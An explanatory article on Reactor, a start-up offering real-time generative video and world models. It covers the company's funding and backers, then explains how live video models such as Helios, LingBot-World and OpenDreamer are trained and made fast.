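# Reactor and its $59 million platform for real-time generative video

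## What did Reactor announce, and who financed it?

Reactor is a San Francisco company that sells software developers a service for running video-generating AI models live over the internet, so that people can steer the video while a model is still making it. Alberto Taiuti and Bryce Schmidtchen founded the company in 2025 and launched it publicly on 28 May 2026, with $59 million from the venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners and other investors. In October 2026 it announced further funding from Sapphire Ventures and the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia, which brought the disclosed total to $74 million.

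### What went on sale

In its launch release, Reactor (2026) called itself "the developer platform for real-time generative video". An AI model produces this kind of video as someone watches, fast enough for the viewer to change what comes next. Developers use the platform through a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, or through an application programming interface (API), to which their own programs send requests. Reactor said that both were available that day and that it would charge by usage, at rates that vary by model. It aimed the release at developers in media and entertainment, robotics and "physical AI", the industry's term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world. Reactor reported active demand from film and television studios and from robotics companies, but named none of them.

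Most AI video services use batch generation. The user writes a description, waits for a finished clip, and must send a new request and wait again to change it. Lightspeed's *The Developer Platform for World Models* (2026), the investor's own account of the deal, contrasts this with Reactor's continuous sessions, in which the connection between user and model stays open. The first frames reach the screen before the model generates later ones, so a new instruction can still affect the later frames.

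In a short code example from Reactor's documentation, a web page connects to a video model named Helios and waits until the session is ready. It then sends the prompt "A serene mountain landscape at sunrise", followed by a command to start. The page displays the frames as they arrive and never receives a video file.

Reactor's business is inference, which means running a trained model to get output from it, as opposed to training, in which the model learns from data. Inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel, and a live session demands more of them than a batch request does. *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (Li and Chen, 2026) explains why. An interactive model keeps several gigabytes of intermediate results on the GPU that serves it and rewrites almost all of them at every step. The system cannot recompute these results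 fast enough to keep up with the user, and approximating them would change the scene. The session therefore occupies its GPU until it ends, even while the user is deciding what to do next.

Descriptions of such products often use two measures of speed, frame rate and latency. Frame rate is the number of pictures the viewer receives each second. Lightspeed cites Genie 3, a Google DeepMind research model that generates 24 frames per second, or one about every 42 milliseconds. Latency means delay, but people in the field use the word for the gap between frames, the time a frame takes to cross the network, or the wait between a user's input and the first picture that reflects it. A stream can look smooth at 24 frames per second and still respond to input a second late. Lightspeed says Reactor's "frame latency" is below 50 milliseconds but doesn't define the term.

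### What "world model" means here

The launch release uses "real-time generative video" and "world models" interchangeably. For Reactor's purposes, a world model generates a scene continuously and responds to the actions of a user or a robot. If the user presses a key to walk forward, the model draws what would come into view. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes one such model, which generates video as the user explores a place, without building an explicit three-dimensional representation of it.

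Reactor's catalogue extends beyond explorable worlds. Ahres's conference profile for *The Next Medium* (2026), a talk on behalf of Reactor at the AI Engineer World's Fair, mentions explorable environments, live editing of video streams, and talking avatars with synchronised speech. An avatar that answers questions is real-time generative video, but few people would call it a world.

Other companies and reporters use "world model" to mean different things. Some use it for software that builds a complete 3D scene, which the user can open in a viewer. TanStack's *World Generation*, a programmers' guide, covers both live worlds and 3D scenes under one command. With Reactor, the developer gets a live world that accepts new prompts. With Marble, a World Labs product, the developer waits for a job to finish and gets a link to a viewer and a set of downloadable assets. World Labs has products of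 both types. In robotics, definitions emphasize prediction. The Information defines world models as foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) that approximate the physics of how objects and people interact with their surroundings. Sacra's *General Intuition*, a profile of a company that trains AI agents, describes the world model as an internal simulator that predicts how an environment will change as the agent acts in it.

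These meanings partly overlap. General Intuition's best-known example, MIRA, was trained on 10,000 hours of the video game *Rocket League*, and people can play in the result. But a headline about investment in "world models" may concern a company that sells 3D scenes or robot software and does not compete with Reactor.

### Between the model makers and the developers

Taiuti described the company's place in the market as "the critical layer between the model labs and the developers", so its users include model makers as well as application developers. Reactor's public documentation includes instructions for model makers. They install Reactor's software, test the model on a local machine, register a name for it, upload the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and publish it. Reactor promised that the model would then be running on its GPUs in under three minutes. Overworld was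 the only model maker to appear in the launch release. Its chief executive, Louis Castricato, said that Reactor's infrastructure helped to bring Overworld's interactive worlds to developers and users.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *A World Model Answers in 40 Milliseconds. The Average Stack Takes 400* (2026), an analysis of the company's financing, Reactor trains no model of its own. Lightspeed similarly describes the team taking open-source research models and rewriting parts of their code until they run fast enough for commercial use. However, Reactor has also been involved in research through its support for a project to reproduce Dreamer4, a published world model. That project released a trained model and the code for training it.

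Reactor went further in the release and claimed that "no platform exists to run these models in production" at global scale. Lightspeed cited three research systems, Genie 3, StreamDiT and CausVid, as evidence of the gap. None of them had an API when Lightspeed wrote, so developers who wanted to use such a model had to rent or buy powerful GPUs and run it themselves, or wait for a company like Reactor to offer it. This is good evidence of an unmet need, but it does not establish that Reactor had no competitors, and both the company and its lead investor had an interest in claiming that it had none.

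### The founders

Taiuti is chief executive and Schmidtchen is chief technology officer. Both were technical leads on the Vision Pro, Apple's mixed-reality headset. Lightspeed says they met on the headset's early team, where they worked on video models and infrastructure. Taiuti then co-founded and was chief technology officer of Luma AI, a start-up that generates video and 3D content. Schmidtchen's background is in computer vision for augmented and virtual reality, and in kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the small programs that run on a GPU to make them faster.

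The combination suits the product. A headset has to redraw its picture almost immediately when the wearer's head moves, and a live video model has to respond with similar speed when the user acts. Luma AI had to serve large generative models to a great many customers. In *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026), Taiuti told *Fortune* that the new company started from the question, "Once the model exists, how do you actually run it?"

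Reactor said that the rest of its team had come from Apple, Netflix, Meta, Google, Adobe, Microsoft and Replicate, a company that hosts AI models for developers. It did not say how many employees it has.

### How secret was the "stealth" period?

A start-up in stealth works without publicity and usually doesn't tell outsiders what it is building. Reactor (2026) put "Emerges from Stealth" in the headline of the PR Newswire version of its announcement, but the phrase was only partly accurate for the product itself.

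The company's public changelog, a dated list of changes to its software and documentation, goes back well before May. Reactor (2026) dates the opening of its documentation site, with an overview and a beginner's guide, to 10 January. According to the same entry, the material came from an older site, so some of it must have existed earlier. On 16 February the company released a Python SDK on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It released its first model, Helios, on 10 March. Helios has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and produces an unending stream that the user can steer with text. On 18 March the company added steering by reference image.

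The software was changing quickly. Between 3 February and 29 March, the changelog lists five entries with "breaking" changes, which stop existing programs from working until developers revise them. One of these, on 26 March, cut off every older version of the SDK. Such notices are useful only if somebody outside the company is already using the product, or at least trying it. It is unknown how many people were doing so, or whether anyone who asked could get an API key.

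By May Reactor was openly preparing for customers. On 8 May it published an explanation of its billing and a notice that the platform was in beta and that its APIs and prices might change. On 10 May *AI firm Reactor unveils early preview of real-time world models* (Nair, 2026) reported a demonstration of the platform for the news app Inshorts, with a comment from Schmidtchen. Reactor published prices in dollars on 18 May.

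So the 28 May statement that the platform was "available today" was true, but a developer who had found the documentation could have read about Helios eleven weeks earlier. The launch added the financing, the list of backers and the press campaign. The product was still in beta. Two months later, Mazi (2026), in *Reactor*, a product listing on the business site Dynamic Business, also treated it as a beta and warned that the limited detail about subscription plans made long-term budgeting uncertain. Mazi dates the public beta to "early 2026", which is reasonable for the software, although the beta notice arrived only in May.

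### What the $59 million consists of

Start-ups usually raise money in stages. A seed round funds the first version of a product, often before there is much to show. A Series A normally comes next and funds growth. The lead investor in a round negotiates the terms and tends to invest the most, and the other investors join on those terms.

Reactor's release announced $59 million "led by Lightspeed Venture Partners", without breaking the sum into rounds. Lightspeed wrote that the total combined a seed round, which it had co-led, with a Series A, which it was leading. It also wrote that the rounds were about six months apart, which places the seed round near the end of November 2025. Lightspeed's portfolio page, *Reactor*, is consistent with that date. It lists 2025 as the year the company began and the year Lightspeed first invested, at the seed stage.

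| Round | Timing | Lead investor | Amount disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | About November 2025 | Lightspeed, with at least one unnamed co-lead | No separate figure |
| Series A | Announced 28 May 2026 | Lightspeed | No separate figure; $59 million together with the seed |
| Addition to the Series A | Announced 5 October 2026 | No separate lead named | No separate figure; total of $74 million |

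The $59 million in the release includes both the seed round and the Series A, but Lightspeed titled its post "Our Series A in Reactor", and Shao refers to "a Series A round announced in May". A reader who combines either phrase with the $59 million will take the whole sum for the Series A. That overstates the round by the size of the seed and makes Reactor look better financed than it was compared with companies that report each round separately. It also obscures the fact that some of the money reached the company half a year before the announcement and presumably paid for the work documented in the changelog.

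Lightspeed took part in both rounds, so it is a very good source on how the funding total breaks down. Its praise for the technology needs more caution. Its post ends with a notice that some of the information comes from third parties and that Lightspeed has not independently verified it.

### The other backers

Reactor named four investors besides Lightspeed at the start of the release: WndrCo, Amplify Partners, Sky9 Capital and FPV Ventures. A fifth, Abstract Ventures, appears only in the company description at the end. Both lists end with "additional investors". Reactor did not say how much each firm invested or which ones joined at the seed stage.

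WndrCo is the investor best known outside the technology industry. TVBEurope, a trade publication for broadcasters, identifies it as the holding company of the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. Katzenberg became an observer on Reactor's board. An observer normally attends board meetings and sees the papers, but has no vote. Reactor hopes to sell to film studios, so Katzenberg's contacts may matter more to it than a vote would to WndrCo, though nobody involved has said so. Reactor did not name its directors. Lightspeed lists two partners, Amber Yang and Bucky Moore, as responsible for its investment, but does not say whether either sits on the board.

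Reactor named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, as a strategic partner and its "preferred cloud provider", but did not list it among the investors. Reactor's sessions run on computers rented from AWS, so AWS earns money when Reactor's customers use the service. Amazon posted the launch release on its own press site, and Jason Bennett, who heads AWS's business with start-ups and venture capital firms, contributed a statement on the need for cheaper inference.

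Reactor's arrangement with AWS is "preferred" rather than exclusive. By October, according to Nexithon Technologies, Reactor had secured Nvidia chips through both AWS and Nebius, another cloud company. The launch release does not state how long the AWS arrangement runs, whether Reactor gets a discount, or whether it has committed to a minimum spend. Those terms matter because computing is likely to be among Reactor's largest expenses, and much of the investors' money may go to its cloud suppliers.

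### The October extension

On 5 October 2026 Reactor announced that NVentures, Nvidia's venture capital arm, and Sapphire Ventures had joined the Series A. Adding investors to a round after its announcement is called an extension, and it lets a company raise more money without starting a new round. Shao puts the total after the extension at $74 million.

Subtracting May's $59 million from the $74 million total leaves $15 million. This is the best available estimate of the new money, but it assumes that both totals count the same kinds of funding. Reactor did not confirm the figure, and its October release gave neither the size of the extension nor a total, according to Nexithon Technologies. Nexithon's analysis first describes Nvidia's investment as "on top of" the $74 million, which would make the total higher. That appears to be a mistake, because the analysis later includes the October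 money in the $74 million, as does Shao's report.

Taiuti told Shao that the money would go towards more computing capacity, a larger team and robot hardware for testing the company's systems. The robot hardware reflects a change of emphasis since May, when Reactor put media and entertainment first and Katzenberg was its most prominent supporter. By October it still reported active projects with Hollywood studios, streaming services and advertising platforms, but it called robots a major focus. Developers who test robot software in simulation normally have to build the objects and arrange the scenes by hand. Taiuti argued that a world model could do some of that work by generating test environments from prompts, and that the engine Reactor had built for interactive media could run these models too.

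Nvidia has its own reasons to be interested in such a company. It develops the Cosmos family of world models, the Isaac tools for robot simulation and the Jetson computers that run AI on board robots, and it sells the GPUs that much of this work runs on. But its investment does not prove that there is a supply agreement. As Nexithon Technologies points out, the October announcement includes no contract for Nvidia to supply Reactor's computing, and AWS, which has its own AI chips, remained the preferred cloud provider.

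It is uncertain when Nvidia first invested. Shao reports that NVentures became a Reactor shareholder in October. The 28 May launch press release is consistent with this because it does not name Nvidia, but the "additional investors" it mentions may include firms that Reactor chose not to list. Nexithon Technologies found a conflict with Reactor's separate launch post in May, which it says already listed NVentures as a participant. If that is right, Nvidia was already a shareholder when Reactor launched publicly, and the October news was either about a second investment or gave the first one more publicity. The timing of Sapphire's investment is clearer. On the morning of the October release, Sapphire partner Anders Ranum published a note saying that the firm was backing Reactor "alongside NVIDIA", and no earlier mention of Sapphire as an investor has been found.

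Reactor has not disclosed its valuation, the price that investors put on the whole company. Lightspeed did not give one in May, and according to Nexithon, the October release omitted it, along with the ownership terms and the type of security the new investors received. Without a valuation, outsiders cannot calculate how much of the company the founders have sold. In a simple purchase of new stock, an investor's share is the amount paid divided by the company's value including that payment. If the October investors did put in $15 million, they would hold 10 per cent of a company worth $150 million or 2.5 per cent of one worth $600 million, and the published figures are consistent with either valuation.

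## How can a model make video while someone steers it?

A model can respond to a viewer partway through a video only if it finishes some frames before it begins others. Most video models finish all their frames at the same time. To build a live model, developers have to change the order in which it works, make it fast enough to keep up with playback, and deal with the errors that the new order introduces. Helios, the first model in Reactor's catalogue, and LingBot-World, which people steer with movement keys, were both converted from ordinary video models in this way.

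### Why an ordinary video model cannot change course

Most current video generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to real videos and the network learns to remove it. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network typically about 50 times, removing some noise at each step. The early steps mainly settle layout and colour, and the later ones refine edges and textures, as Yuan, Yin and colleagues observed in *Helios* (2026), the paper that introduced the Helios model.

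The network works on a compressed grid of numbers instead of pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, converts video into this much smaller grid, and its decoder turns the finished grid back into pictures. One time slice of the grid is called a latent frame. In Wan 2.1, the Alibaba model family behind much of the work described here, the first latent frame represents one picture and each later one represents four, so a five-second clip of 81 pictures becomes 21 latent frames.

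The program then cuts the latent frames into small patches, or tokens, and passes them through layers of attention, in which each token takes in information from the others. Ordinary video models use bidirectional attention, which lets each frame draw on both earlier and later frames. This helps the model make the start of a movement fit its end.

Suppose a user asks for a car driving through a forest and decides, after 25 of the 50 steps, that snow should start falling two seconds into the video. No frame is ready to show yet, because all 81 are still partly noise. The program could use a new prompt for the remaining steps, but that prompt would affect every frame, including the first, and the layout would already be largely fixed. The program also cannot keep the first two seconds and redo the rest, because those two seconds are unfinished and their content still depends on the frames after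 them.

The alternative is to wait for the whole clip. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) timed the smallest Wan 2.1 model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The model took 103 seconds to deliver a five-second video, and all the frames arrived together.

### Generating the video in order

A live model divides the video into chunks, short runs of frames, and makes them in order. Each chunk still starts as noise and still goes through diffusion, but the model completes it before it begins the next. This is autoregressive generation, and it rests on a standard rule of probability:

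p(x₁, …, x_N | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Here xᵢ is chunk i, N is the number of chunks, cᵢ is the instruction in force while the model makes chunk i, and c is the full list of instructions. The symbol ∏ means multiplication over all the chunks. The probability of the whole video is the probability of the first chunk, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

A new prompt or key press enters through cᵢ. If the user types something while the model is making chunk 7, the program can leave c₁ to c₇ unchanged and put the new text into c₈. No earlier chunk depends on c₈, so the frames on the screen remain valid, and the model must continue from them. An instruction that arrives just after a chunk has begun must wait for the next one, so longer chunks make responses slower.

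Developers usually make a network follow this formula by replacing bidirectional attention with causal attention. A mask lets tokens draw on their own chunk and earlier chunks, but not on later ones. Frames within a chunk still influence each other in both directions. The model can no longer adjust the beginning of a video to suit its end, but this would be impossible in a live session anyway because nobody knows yet what the user will ask for.

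With smaller chunks, the model can respond sooner, but the GPU does less useful work in each pass. Huang and colleagues built one version of their model that makes three latent frames at a time and another that makes one. On an H100, the first version started delivering frames after 0.69 seconds and produced 17.0 frames per second. The second started after 0.45 seconds but produced 8.9 frames per second, about half the 16 that its video needs for normal playback.

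### What the KV cache stores

Each new chunk has to fit everything that came before it. The KV cache avoids most of the work of reprocessing that past for every chunk.

In an attention layer, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of each token's value to mix in. Under causal attention, later frames cannot influence a finished chunk, so its keys and values never change, and the program can compute them once and store them in a cache. For the next chunk, it computes queries, keys and values only for the new tokens and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. This caching would fail with bidirectional attention, because each new chunk would change the results for all the earlier ones.

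*Connected Self Forcing* (2026), a paper on training such models, writes one turn of the cycle as two operations:

x̂ᵢ = G(zᵢ ; C₍<ᵢ₎ , c)

Cᵢ = G_KV(x̂ᵢ ; C₍<ᵢ₎ , c)

In the first operation, the generator G turns noise zᵢ into a finished chunk x̂ᵢ, using the text c and the cache from all earlier chunks, C₍<ᵢ₎. In the second, the same network processes the finished chunk again, also using c, and writes the chunk's keys and values, Cᵢ, into the cache. The paper keeps the text constant, but in a live session it changes, and cache entries written under the old prompt may then carry traces of that prompt into the new scene. That would make a model slow to stop following an old instruction even after it has received the new one.

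Because the cache can't grow without limit, Huang and colleagues keep the keys and values of only the most recent latent frames, dropping the oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. Earlier causal models recomputed the cache each time this window moved. In the team's tests on ten-second videos, recomputing ran at 4.6 frames per second, compared with 16.1 for the rolling cache.

Their first attempt at a rolling cache produced video that flickered badly. The first latent frame encodes a single picture, so its statistics differ from those of all the others. The model had always had access to that frame during training, so it had not learned to generate video after the rolling cache dropped it. The team solved this by blocking the model's access to the first chunk while it generated the last one during training.

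### Cutting 50 steps to a handful

Even with chunks and caching, a model is too slow if each chunk still needs 50 steps. At each step, an ordinary model usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Fifty steps therefore require 100 passes through the network. Huang and colleagues' live model makes four passes per chunk, plus a fifth to write the cache.

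It works at noise levels of 1000, 750, 500 and 250 on a scale of 1000. At each level the network predicts the fully clean chunk in one step. The program then adds fresh noise at the next lower level and repeats the prediction, so each pass can correct the one before.

An ordinary diffusion model produces poor pictures if it skips steps. Developers have to train it to take large steps through distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns from a slow "teacher". The most common method for live video is distribution matching distillation (DMD). The student makes a video, the program adds noise to it, and two other networks estimate how to remove the noise. One network has learned from the teacher what good videos look like, while the other keeps learning what the student's videos look like. The difference between their estimates shows how to adjust the student. The student's videos only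 have to resemble the teacher's as a group, so the student does not have to retrace the teacher's 50 steps.

Newer models use even fewer steps. Helios uses three, and Matrix-Game 4.0, a game model from the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, uses one. Kunlun reports a steady 83 frames per second on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, according to 金融界's *昆仑万维Matrix-Game 4.0上线Reactor，首次以平台服务形态面向全球开放* (2026), which covered the model's arrival on Reactor on 15 November 2026. The pictures are small, at 480p.

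### Training on real frames, generating from imperfect ones

The obvious way to train a chunk-by-chunk model is to add noise to one chunk of a real video and have the network restore it, using the real earlier chunks as context. This method, called teacher forcing, is efficient because a GPU can train on all the chunks of a video in parallel.

In use, however, the model has to continue from frames it made itself instead of real ones, and these contain small faults. If one chunk comes out slightly too colourful, the next starts from that and may add a little more colour. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. In video, colours typically grow more saturated, or edges too sharp, the longer the model runs.

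Diffusion forcing is a partial remedy. The developer adds a different, random amount of noise to each frame of the real video, so the network learns to work from damaged context. But random noise on real footage does not look much like the mistakes a video model makes.

Huang and colleagues removed the mismatch with Self Forcing, a method in which the model generates video during training exactly as it does in use. The model starts from noise, makes the first chunk, writes it to the KV cache, makes the second chunk from the first, and continues to the end of the clip. The training program then evaluates the whole video, for example with DMD, so training can correct faults that build up across chunks.

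Done naively, this would exhaust the GPU's memory. To work out how each parameter should change, the program has to store the intermediate results of every calculation it corrects, and a full clip involves several steps for each of many chunks. To save memory, Huang's team started from a model that needs only four steps, corrected only the last step carried out for each chunk, and did not trace errors back through the cache into earlier chunks. If training always ran all four steps, only the fourth would improve, so for each clip the program picks a random step at which to stop and treats the output there as final.

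The model can stop early because it can estimate a clean picture at any noise level. *Solaris* (2026), which describes a multiplayer world model for *Minecraft*, gives this estimate as the noisy frame minus σ times the network's output, where σ is the noise level.

The experiments used the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model at 832 × 480 pixels. The team first adapted it to causal attention with 16,000 examples generated by the original model. Self Forcing then took about an hour and a half on 64 H100s, and its DMD version needed only text prompts, with no video data. The scores below come from VBench, an automated test of picture quality and of how well a video matches its prompt. All three methods used four steps and DMD.

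| Training method | Three latent frames at a time | One latent frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Diffusion forcing | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| Self Forcing | 84.31 | 84.26 |

The right-hand column is more informative because going from three latent frames to one triples the number of times the model has to build on its own output. Both older methods lose points, while Self Forcing barely changes. The original Wan model, which makes the whole clip at once, scored 84.26, so converting it to live generation caused no measurable drop in VBench score.

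These were five-second clips, though. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still declines when the model runs for much longer than it did in training, and that their way of saving memory may prevent it from learning connections across long stretches of time. Yuan and colleagues tested such methods and also found that a model trained to generate five chunks often deteriorated badly after the fifth. Later developers had models generate tens of seconds or even minutes of video during training, but the computing demands mostly limited this approach to small models.

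Exposure bias is not the only cause of decay. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points to colour shifts and blurring in models that had already trained on their own output. Whether a model can be steered is a separate question from how much this decay limits a long session.

### CausVid and StreamDiT

CausVid and StreamDiT, two of the research systems that Lightspeed cited at Reactor's launch, were important but already dated as technology.

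CausVid, from 2024, combined most of the ingredients described so far: causal attention, a KV cache, diffusion forcing, and DMD to reduce 50 steps to four. DMD is supposed to compare the student's videos with the teacher's, but CausVid's training videos came from diffusion forcing, with real footage as context. As Huang and colleagues point out, training therefore improved a kind of output that the model never produces in use. Self Forcing corrected this. With the same base model and GPU, it matched CausVid's 17.0 frames per second and raised the VBench score from 81.20 to 84.31.

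StreamDiT, from 2025, instead keeps a moving buffer of frames at graded noise levels, with the oldest almost clean and the newest almost pure noise. After each round of denoising, it displays the oldest frames and adds fresh noise at the back. The denoising of neighbouring frames overlaps, which helps the video flow smoothly. Huang and colleagues object to this family of methods because a user's instruction arrives when the next several frames are already partly made, so those frames can only partly follow it. They base this objection on how the methods work and did not test StreamDiT itself.

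By the time Reactor launched, developers had moved on from both designs. Some refined the training of small models, while others, including the Helios team, got a model ten times larger to run at a similar speed.

### Helios

Researchers at Peking University, ByteDance, Canva and a smaller Chinese company, Chengdu Anu Intelligence, developed Helios and published the paper in March 2026. The two lead authors did the work as interns at ByteDance. According to the paper, no ByteDance product uses Helios.

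Helios is based on the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 and was trained on 800,000 clips of less than ten seconds each. It generates video chunk by chunk but, unlike the standard recipe, uses neither causal attention nor a KV cache.

The model treats live video as a series of continuations. Its input consists of a history of clean frames and a new chunk that starts as noise, both of fixed length. The model removes the noise from the chunk, the program adds the result to the history, and the cycle repeats. The same model can also make video from text alone if the history is empty, animate a picture if the history contains only that picture, or extend a clip if the history contains one.

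Attention between the history and the new chunk runs in both directions, as in the original Wan model, so the results for the history change at every step and can't be cached. When Yuan's team tried adding a causal mask, training became unstable and each chunk tended to show a new, unrelated scene. Self Forcing works well with causal attention, but this result suggests that a large model can lose a lot when developers impose a mask that it did not have in its original training.

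Helios has no cache, so it has to process its history again at every step, which is practical only because the history is heavily compressed. In the published settings, the history covers 20 latent frames, or roughly 80 pictures. The two most recent frames keep their normal level of detail, the two before them are coarser, and the sixteen oldest are much coarser still, on the theory that distant frames contribute only the general look of the scene. The whole history takes up as many tokens as two and a half latent frames normally would, an eightfold reduction. Li and Chen's account of live sessions, with gigabytes of cached results on the GPU, therefore fits Helios less well than other models, because Helios needs to carry over little more than its recent latent frames.

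Helios also starts the new chunk at low resolution, when noise hides the detail anyway, and moves to full resolution in three stages. This cuts the number of tokens to 7/16 of the original. Distillation then reduces the 50 steps to three and removes the second prediction at each step.

Yuan and colleagues measured the speed after each stage of training, on one H100 and at 384 × 640 pixels:

| Model | What changed | Frames per second |
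|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | Starting point | 0.33 |
| Helios-Base | Continues from a compressed history | 0.54 |
| Helios-Mid | Starts each chunk at low resolution | 1.05 |
| Helios-Distilled | Three steps instead of 50 | 19.53 |

Distillation accounts for most of the gain. The total speed-up over Wan in this table is about 59-fold. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 128-fold but doesn't name the model used for comparison. Helios is very fast for its size. Krea, another 14-billion-parameter live model, reached 6.74 frames per second in the same test. The measurements include decoding and prompt processing but not network delay between server and user. They come from the researchers' own hardware, so Reactor's version may run at a different speed.

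Helios also uses its own method to counter exposure bias. It trains on real history, as in teacher forcing, but the training program damages that history to imitate a model's typical faults. The program treats each past frame separately, changing the exposure, adding noise or blurring the picture in some frames and leaving others clean. When the team left this out, the overall quality score of Helios-Base fell from 6.47 to 4.70 out of 10. Helios also always keeps the video's first frame in its history as a reference for colour and identity, and numbers frames relative to the current chunk so that their positions stay within its training range.

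This takes much less compute than Self Forcing, because each training step generates one chunk instead of a long series. It seems to work about as well. A version of Helios trained with Self Forcing scored 6.11, compared with 6.34 for the standard version.

Helios has a small lead over other live models. On videos of up to 1,440 frames, it scores 7.08 in the paper's text but 6.94 in the table, where the runner-up, a 1.3-billion-parameter model named Reward Forcing, scores 6.88. In a separate study with 200 completed questionnaires, people preferred Helios to the models they compared it with. The authors warn that automatic scores match human judgement poorly. They also report flicker where one chunk meets the next, and they tested no resolution above 384 × 640.

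A prompt enters Helios through a separate attention layer that acts only on the new chunk, so it does not act directly on the history. According to Reactor's documentation, Helios works in chunks of 33 frames, and a prompt sent while the model is running takes effect from the next chunk. At 19.5 frames per second, one chunk takes about 1.7 seconds to make.

Switching prompts abruptly can cause a visible jump in the video, so the Helios paper describes a gradual transition. The program turns the old and new prompts into lists of numbers, e⁽¹⁾ and e⁽²⁾, and feeds the model a series of mixtures, (1 − λ)e⁽¹⁾ + λe⁽²⁾, with λ rising from 0 to 1. This makes the change look smoother, but it takes longer.

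### Steering with movement keys

Text works well for requesting a snowstorm but poorly for walking down a corridor, because a person who is moving makes several small corrections every second, and each has to have a definite effect on the view. LingBot-World, from Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant, accepts the W, A, S and D keys that computer games use for movement.

Robbyant's *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) states the training goal as making real footage as likely as possible under

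p(x_t, …, x_{t+L} | all frames before t, a_t, …, a_{t+L})

where x_t is the frame at time t, a_t is the user's action at that moment, and L sets how far ahead the model predicts. The structure is the same as in the earlier formula, with actions in place of the prompt. But the actions have a much finer grain. A prompt may stay the same for dozens of chunks, while the action can change with every frame. If the model makes several frames at once, the program needs an action for each of them before it starts, and in a live session it can only use the keys that the user has pressed so far.

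Key presses can be converted into camera movements before they reach the network. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for explorable world models, converted each movement command into a sequence of camera poses (positions and viewing directions) and gave these to LingBot-World. Holding W becomes a path straight ahead, and the model draws what a camera on that path would record. This gives the user precise control, but only over the viewpoint. LingBot-World users still have to write text to change the weather or make something happen in the scene.

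Key control also requires different training data. The internet has plenty of video with descriptions, but very little with a record of which keys someone pressed. Robbyant used three sources: recordings of games with the player's inputs and camera data, scenes rendered in the game software Unreal Engine along known camera paths, and ordinary video for which another program estimated the camera's movement. It also wrote a set of captions that describe the place but leave out all movement, because the model could otherwise learn to take its motion from the text and rely less on the keys.

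LingBot-World started from Wan 2.2, a successor to the model Helios was built on. Robbyant followed the familiar pattern to convert it to live use, first teaching it to follow actions while it was still a slow bidirectional model, then switching it to causal attention and distilling it to a few steps. The company reports 16 frames per second with a delay of under a second. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0, which switches to causal generation during the main training, before distillation. Version 2.0 also adds two AI agents, a "pilot" that plans and carries out a character's actions and a "director" that introduces new elements into the scene. The instruction cᵢ can therefore come from a program as well as a person.

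Matrix-Game 4.0 adds another kind of input, a rough structural sketch of the scene produced by a conventional game engine. Its developers at Kunlun's Skywork AI argue that a video model should not have to keep track of a game's rules while it draws. As 一水 (2026) explains in *全球首款 ！中国团队把游戏世界模型塞进一张5090，还开源了*, the engine receives the player's input, updates the positions, health points and score, and produces the sketch. The video model then turns the sketch into the finished picture, so a drawing error can't change who is winning. However, a person or an AI coding agent has to write the game first, whereas LingBot-World can start from an image or a description.

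### OpenDreamer

OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, shows how developers train an action-driven model from scratch. Diego Martí Monsó, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu published it on 20 July 2026, with computing power and software support from Reactor.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which, unlike Helios, was built as a simulator for an AI agent to practise in. The agent learned *Minecraft* from recorded play and from practice inside the world model, and became the first to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. That task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The simulator has to get the consequences of actions right, and it has to be fast because the agent needs a great deal of practice. The paper reports more than 20 frames per second on one GPU, with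 four denoising steps per frame. When people tried 16 tasks inside the model, they could complete 14.

DeepMind described the system but left out much of the training recipe. *OpenDreamer* (2026), a summary of the project by the software company Noqta, explains how the reproduction works. An autoencoder first compresses the game's pictures about a hundredfold. It learns by filling in parts of the pictures that are hidden during training. A second network, the dynamics model, then predicts the next compressed frame. It has 1.6 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Helios.

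The dynamics model receives actions as separate tokens. A session is a sequence of blocks, one per moment, and each block holds the previous action and the tokens for the current frame. If the player has just dragged the mouse left, that action goes in the same block as the frame it helped produce. Some attention layers work within a single frame, and others connect each frame only to earlier ones. The model trains on many recorded pairs of actions and results, and learns how the frame tends to change after each input.

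Each block also contains one token for the noise level and one for the size of the denoising step. The step-size token is part of shortcut forcing, which trains the network to take steps of different sizes and to make one large step reach the same result as several small ones. Dreamer 4 and OpenDreamer can therefore run in a few steps without the separate teacher and student that DMD requires. OpenDreamer uses diffusion forcing for its context frames, which means it trains on recorded frames with added noise instead of on its own output, as Self Forcing does.

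The team began with CoinRun, a simple platform game that fits on one GPU, and used it to work out how to divide a larger amount of computation between model size and training data. The best model size grew with computation to the power of 0.56, and the best amount of data with computation to the power of 0.44. With ten times the computation, they should make the model about 3.6 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as much data. They then moved on to *Minecraft* recordings.

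Much of the project's value is in its account of what went wrong. The first problem was the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training. With an optimiser called LaProp, the error would jump suddenly and at random. Another, Muon, was stable, but the comparison alone took about 400 hours on Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Training also became unstable when the team used low-precision numbers in the wrong places. They ended up using low precision for most of the multiplication and full precision for the stored parameters and the final output.

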